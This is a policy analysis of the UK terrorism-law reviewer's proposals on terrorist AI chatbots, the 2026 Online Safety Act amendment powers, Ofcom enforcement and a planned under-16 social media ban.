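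A terrorist chatbot is hard to define. Hall first considered making it an offence to create or supply any AI with the intention that it generate statements supporting a banned group, or statements that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging terrorism. He rejected this as too broad because it would cover someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire. It might also cover the developers of ordinary models, because the law can treat a person who is virtually certain of a result as intending it, and a company with millions of users may be virtually certain that some of them will generate terrorist material.

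A narrower version would apply only to programs designed to generate such statements, and only to defendants who knew this and intended or believed that somebody would use them that way. Hall found this more acceptable but foresaw "immense difficulties" in proving it. What terrorist groups circulate, including branded propaganda and pictures of atrocities, is often legal under the terrorism offences, so a defendant could say that the chatbot was supposed to produce only legal material.

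Hall therefore preferred an offence of making programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would probably cover most terrorist propaganda without requiring its makers to be treated as terrorists. In the slightly different formal recommendation at the end of the report, he asks the government to consider legislating against the "creation or possession" of such programs, and mentions only racial and religious hatred.

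This offence would be easier to prove, but it would miss some terrorism. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) describes Jacob Graham, who intended to help others carry out bombings for an anti-government and ecological cause. A chatbot built to recruit for that cause could do so without stirring up hatred against any race or religion. Even the bot that praised Islamic State to Hall might fall outside the offence if it glorified the group without attacking anyone else's religion.

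The offence would not close the gap in the Online Safety Act by itself either, because it would punish people for making or having a program. Unless Parliament also changed the Act's definition of terrorism content, a platform would still have to decide whether each message from the chatbot amounted to one of the existing offences.

### From urgency to caution

In a newspaper article in January 2024, Hall argued that new laws were necessary. Sims, in *Radicalisation threat posed by AI chatbots must be countered*, reported the article as a warning that AI could recruit a new generation of violent extremists. But in the report published in July 2025, Hall concluded that there was "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem". He was not aware of anyone designing chatbots for terrorist radicalisation. He added that the makers of such chatbots might be overseas or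 impossible to identify, and that anyone running a terrorist bot farm in Britain would probably be committing other terrorism offences too.

The change happened faster than the publication dates suggest. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, normally sends the Home Secretary a draft of his annual report in November, and this one cites *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism*, a speech he gave in London on 22 October 2024. Chatbot radicalisation was still the AI danger that concerned him most. But he wanted lawmakers to respond to "clear use-cases" and be ready to pass new laws quickly, which is consistent with finding that no such cases had appeared yet. He also admitted that he was assuming, without proof, that terrorist content causes real-world terrorism, though he thought attacks inspired by the Christchurch footage supported this.

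In the speech, Hall compared cars with the internet. People accept cars, even though terrorists use them to kill, because of safety approvals, driving tests and licences. The internet grew up with few effective rules, which led to what he called moral panic. He thought the companies building the largest AI models were more like car makers, since they are few, spend heavily and accept the need for product safety. App makers and users are harder to regulate. Hall had easily created an Osama bin Laden chatbot on a popular platform and suspected that "no amount of upstream regulation" could have stopped him.

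That gives some support to a criminal offence aimed at individuals, even if regulation works well for the big companies. In the annex, Hall argued for acting early because the law was slow to respond to the internet, and because the internet has exposed many vulnerable loners, including children. He thought it might help to prohibit the conduct in advance, or at least to work out how the law could change if necessary. This argument supports preparing an offence, and he accordingly recommended that the government "consider" one.

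### The government's reply

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied on 11 December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She acknowledged practical difficulties in applying terrorism law to upstream actors such as AI developers and data engineers. She wrote that the Home Office was already considering legislation as part of wider plans for AI, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in that work. She did not provide a draft offence or a timetable.

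Her summary of Hall's view was more reassuring than the annex. She noted his conclusion that existing law is generally sufficient where somebody intends to use generative AI for terrorist purposes, but he reached that conclusion about planning attacks. About chatbot radicalisation, he had written that existing terrorism law would "rarely if at all" allow a chatbot's trainer or distributor to be prosecuted.

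When Mahmood replied, Parliament was already considering a similar tool-based offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying AI image generators made for producing child sexual abuse images. Such an offence is easier to define than Hall's, because a court can usually recognise an illegal image of a child without asking what its maker wanted viewers to do. It also addressed an existing problem. Hall noted that people had already adapted models to generate child abuse material, whereas he knew of no equivalent chatbots for terrorist radicalisation.

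In April 2026, Hall reported that the government had accepted his recommendation to consider a hatred offence for people who create and distribute specially trained terrorist chatbots. It had not committed to creating the offence. Hall complained in the same report that "slow law lags behind fast tech", and planned to devote his final annual report to the digital side of terrorism.

Hall announced in *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006* that the government had also commissioned him to review the offence of encouraging terrorism under section 1. The review's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover how the offence has worked since 2006, why some arrests do not lead to prosecution, how it should operate online and whether the law needs to change. They do not mention AI, but the question about the online environment is broad enough to include a chatbot that posts in public. The offence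 fits a closed loop less well, because section 1 concerns statements to the public. Hall had warned in the annex that extending the offence to private communications would have far-reaching consequences, not all of them desirable.

It is unclear who will finish the review. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded Hall on 23 November 2026, and the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) does not mention the review. At the end of November, the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation named Jones as the new reviewer but still carried Hall's first-person request for views.

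## What did Hall make of the 2026 plans to change the Act?

Hall understood why the government wanted to update the Online Safety Act quickly, but he thought its method gave Parliament too little chance to examine the changes. In early March 2026, ministers asked for two new powers. The proposed section 216A would let them amend any provision of the Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and section 214A would let them restrict children's access to online services. Hall published a note on each. Parliament granted both powers in April, without the safeguard he had suggested for section 216A. By then he doubted that anyone could police online content well enough, and he wanted children under 16 off social media.

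### Amending the Act by regulation

The government meant to use section 216A to keep the promise it made after the Grok scandal to bring chatbots clearly within the Act. Under its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), regulations could impose duties similar to those of social networks and search engines on the providers of chatbots that the Act did not yet cover, and give Ofcom matching powers over them. The regulations could also exempt some kinds of AI service. The government said it could not write the duties into the Bill because it did not yet know which would work, and it did not want to wait for another Bill once it had consulted.

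Hall replied on 3 March in his note *Round 2* (2026). He accepted that Acts of Parliament are slow and that the Online Safety Act could become obsolete as technology changes. He saw "serious drawbacks and insufficient safeguards" in the proposed powers, though he did not argue that such powers are necessarily wrong.

The only limit on the power was that regulations had to aim at reducing the risk to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism. Each House would vote once on the regulations and could not amend them. An MP who wanted chatbot companies to remove terrorist propaganda, but objected to a definition in the same regulations, would have to accept or reject all of them.

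Hall also asked whether Parliament would have enough time and independent information, or would have to rely on briefings from government and lobbyists. Ofcom could have provided independent analysis, but he thought it saw its job as implementing the rules, not arguing for changes to them.

The government considered the power "appropriately constrained and predictable", because the new duties would resemble existing ones and both Houses would have to approve them. This partly answers Hall, since Parliament can reject regulations that go too far. But Parliament still cannot amend them, and the section lists only examples of the duties ministers may impose.

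Hall's most specific warning was that such a wide power would in principle let ministers create new criminal offences. He suggested an amendment to rule this out, but acknowledged that he might have missed something. Section 216A might even let a minister create the tool-type offence for terrorist chatbots that Hall had found so hard to define, using regulations that MPs could not amend.

### "Legislating at speed to allow itself to legislate at speed"

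Minutes after Hall published that note, Graham Smith, a lawyer who blogs about internet law, drew his attention to section 214A, which the government had added to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. In *Another Software Update to Online Safety*, dated 4 March 2026, Hall called it a "double-whammy". Ministers would again be able to make law with little parliamentary scrutiny, and this time they had asked for the power at the very end of the Bill's passage, so Parliament would scrutinise the power itself less than the rest of the Bill.

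He also noted that ministers could impose restrictions on any internet service, including those outside the Online Safety Act, and that it was unclear whether they intended this. Other critics shared his worry about scrutiny. According to Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*, they feared that the two amendments would weaken democratic oversight and give ministers too much power.

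Hall had some sympathy with the aim of section 214A. He thought that reducing children's exposure to terrorism content would make them less likely to become extremists, and that the existing Act did not protect them well enough. But he foresaw that it would be hard to explain why a law that keeps people under 16 away from social media or chatbots should leave 17-year-olds or young adults exposed to the same material. One answer is that adults have a stronger right to free expression. Hall replied that hardly anyone had worked out how that right applies online, for example whether "brain-rot" videos deserve as much protection as journalism, and rules for children only could be a way of avoiding the question.

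### What Parliament enacted

Both Bills became law on 29 April 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section protects only section 234, on the meaning of "harm", from amendment. It does not prevent ministers from creating offences, so Parliament did not adopt Hall's fix.

The government must report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on its progress towards regulations, unless it publishes draft regulations first. On 9 November, more than six months after the power became law, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) still described bringing AI services into the Act as only a plan.

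Regulations could solve some of the problems Hall had identified. For AI-generated content, section 216A sets aside the rule that material on a user-to-user service counts only if users generated it. Ministers could therefore impose duties covering a chatbot's private replies, or posts by a social network's own bot. They can also amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including section 192, so they could say who controls a chatbot.

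The Act's dependence on criminal offences would be harder to remove. The section defines illegal AI-generated content as illegal content that is AI-generated, and terrorism content still means content that amounts to a terrorism offence. If a chatbot praises Islamic State to a user in a closed loop and nobody has committed an offence, a duty to deal with illegal content would not cover the praise. Ministers can change the Act's definitions, but only to reduce harm from illegal content or from crime, so a company might challenge regulations that extended the duties to lawful propaganda.

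The part of the power that covers crime suits attack planning better, because a user who plans an attack is already committing an offence. Regulations could require the company to design its service to prevent this use, without anyone having to decide whether each answer is terrorism content.

Hall pointed out that section 216A does not ban the possession or sharing of AI tools designed to create illegal content. When he wrote, the Bill banned this only for generators of child sexual abuse images. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *Online Safety* that the final Act also targets generators of intimate images.

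Section 214A passed too. The House of Lords had wanted something close to an immediate ban on under-16s using social media. The government preferred a broad power to act later, but accepted extra procedural safeguards and committed more clearly to using the power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The enacted section lets ministers require the services they specify to block or restrict access by children up to a chosen age, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety*. The restriction can apply to a whole service or only to certain functions.

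### Can the authorities have terrorism content removed?

Hall had been saying for some months that the Act could not do everything that had been promised of it. According to Computer Weekly's *UK national security strategy failing to account for online world*, he said in a speech on 2 December 2025 that nothing in the Act allows the authorities to take down content or order technology companies to do so. His special adviser, Adam Hadley, had recently found a Facebook account that was openly labelled as affiliated to Islamic State. It displayed a diagram of the deadliest places to stab somebody, which had been online for at least a month and stayed up after it was reported to Facebook. Hall still supported the Act's principles but wanted the government to be clearer about what the Act can and cannot do.

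His claim goes too far if read literally. The Act lets Ofcom issue notices that require a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism content in public posts and take it down swiftly. Ofcom can also fine companies that breach their duties and ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from a platform or block access to it, as Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

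Hall is right about a case like the Facebook diagram, because neither a notice nor a court order lets an official tell Facebook to delete one particular post. A notice requires a company to search for a whole category of material, and a court order affects an entire service. Parliament has since created such a power for unlawful weapons content. Section 21 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for an authorised officer to send a removal notice to a platform or search engine. For terrorism, the nearest equivalent is the unused notice power in section 3 of the Terrorism Act 2006.

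Police can also get content removed without a formal order. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall noted that a specialist police unit had got 223 pieces of terrorist content removed that year. He thought this number very low, given how much terrorist content there is.

### Fifty people

Hall was equally doubtful that Ofcom could enforce the existing duties. In March 2026 he told the Press Association that Ofcom had "only got 50 people" in its enforcement team to deal with uncooperative companies, many of them overseas. He said there was so much content that platforms either would not moderate it or could not moderate it well enough. An Ofcom spokesperson replied that the regulator was implementing and enforcing the Act and that "change is happening", according to Bernama's *UK Terror Laws Watchdog* (2026).

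Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, later told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that online safety had added 450 people to the organisation. Hall's much smaller figure is consistent with this because it covered only the enforcement team. Cheshire said Ofcom had to spend a year and a half writing codes before it could measure companies against them, and was only now starting to focus on results.

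An early result came in October 2026, when Ofcom announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. Monitoring a company's complaints system takes far fewer people than checking its posts, so 50 enforcers may achieve more than Hall's comparison suggests. The approach works less well for the overseas platforms that worried him most, since a company that ignores Ofcom is unlikely to send it reports.

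### Keeping under-16s off social media

These doubts led Hall to prefer limits on children's access. If nobody could remove enough of the dangerous material, keeping children off the services that carried it seemed easier. In the March interview he said his "own personal view" was that under-16s should be off social media, and described regulating content as the difficult and imperfect alternative.

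He had already pointed to Australia's ban in a *Telegraph* article in January, admitting that it was "partial and circumventable" but comparing it to compulsory seat belts and the smoking ban in pubs. He also said that terrorist chatbots and imitations of famous mass killers, "always present and eager to please", were the worst companions for disturbed teenagers such as Axel Rudakubana and Nicholas Prosper, according to The Independent's *Britain urged to enforce Australian-style social media ban for teenagers*. Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and Prosper killed his mother and two siblings. Both had looked at extreme violence online, though the authorities did not classify either case as terrorism.

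The examples do not support a social media ban very well. Both killers were over 16 when they attacked, so a ban could have helped only by changing what they saw when they were younger. Hall's broader concern about children has better support. Children accounted for 39 of the 248 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2024, up from 10 arrests in 2014. Those figures show that more children are coming to the attention of counter-terrorism police, but not how many a ban would have stopped.

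An age limit would also depend on enforcement by Ofcom, which Hall considered too small. In his note of 3 March, he warned that a service might ignore the rules, that Ofcom might not notice or might choose not to investigate, and that even a successful intervention takes time. He cautioned against expecting new laws to solve the internet's problems with "a legislative click of the fingers". His preference for an age limit still makes some sense, because checking whether a platform tests its users' ages is simpler than judging millions of posts. But an overseas forum that ignores its duty to remove terrorist material may not apply an age limit either.

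The government has since announced a ban for under-16s, to take effect in spring 2027. In a July 2026 Techdirt article, the campaigners Paige Collings and Jillian York write that it will cover Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. Its full scope is less certain. Smith reports that a minister described it in early November as covering platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. The Culture Secretary has suggested that it might also include online marketplaces with messaging.

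As the minister described it, the ban would not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. A 14-year-old could lose access to TikTok and still have the kind of companion chatbot Hall feared. Section 214A would also let ministers restrict chatbots, but only if they specified them.

### Did Hall change his mind?

*The Terrorism Acts in 2024* is a poor guide to what Hall thought of the two Bills. It came out on the day they became law, but he was drafting it in October 2025. On chatbots, it refers readers to his previous report and records the government's response. It does not revise his criticism of the Act's definition of terrorism content.

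It does contain one example of criminal law influencing platforms. In 2024 the government banned the Terrorgram collective, an online network of neo-Nazi propagandists. Because the group had no leaders in Britain to arrest, Hall thought the practical effect was probably limited to supporting allies and sending a signal to technology companies. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism expected the ban to make a real difference to how readily companies removed the group's material. This is consistent with Hall's earlier view that a new offence could be useful even if it led to few prosecutions. In his December speech, he asked the government to examine whether banning powers could also be used against online movements that revere mass murderers but are not organisations.

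Hall's emphasis changed. In 2022 he proposed clearer definitions so that companies could identify terrorism content, and worried that a low threshold would endanger free speech. By March 2026 he said that content moderation would not deal with the problem. He had also become more impatient with opponents of regulation. In the December speech he called it naive and undemocratic to treat all internet regulation as bad, arguing that a society should be able to control its digital life through its laws.

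Hall returned to this theme in October 2026, a month before his term ended. He told the audience at the Battle of Ideas festival in London that he was "these days, less tolerant of free speech than perhaps many of you", according to Lownie (2026) in *UK terror watchdog*.

### Critics on both sides

Smith shares Hall's concern about hasty lawmaking but is more pessimistic about the Act. He argues that its foundations are defective and doubts that a list of repairs can fix them. He expects the law to keep alternating between flexible powers and detailed rules. He also objects to designing the law around a few giant social networks. The government's own impact assessment estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80 per cent of them businesses with fewer than ten employees. A volunteer running a small forum needs to know in advance what the law requires, which is harder if ministers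 can rewrite it by regulation.

Digital rights groups think the Act already restricts too much. In *Free expression online*, the Open Rights Group explains how the Act's duties affect moderation decisions and, through them, the rights of users and internet businesses. Collings and York make a similar case against the under-16 ban. They argue that it will require adults as well as children to prove their age, although no reliable method of doing so protects their privacy, and that young people will lose educational videos, local events and contact with distant friends. Hall's comparison with seat belts does not answer this objection, because drivers can wear a seat belt without showing identification or giving up a source of information.

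Several people who helped to create the Act think the problem is Ofcom, the regulator. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Culture Secretary, said in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that the Act lets Ofcom do more than it is prepared to do. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft Bill, said Parliament had intended platforms to look for illegal content themselves, but Ofcom denies that they have this duty. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, advised against replacing the Act because companies would have less reason to comply in the meantime and enforcement had barely begun.

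Their argument challenges Hall's case for the ban more directly than the free-speech objections do. Hall concluded that moderation could not cope with the volume of content, while Collins believes Ofcom has not yet required platforms to do the searching Parliament intended. The same hearing began with Ofcom's finding, discouraging for both of them, that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child-safety duties came into force.
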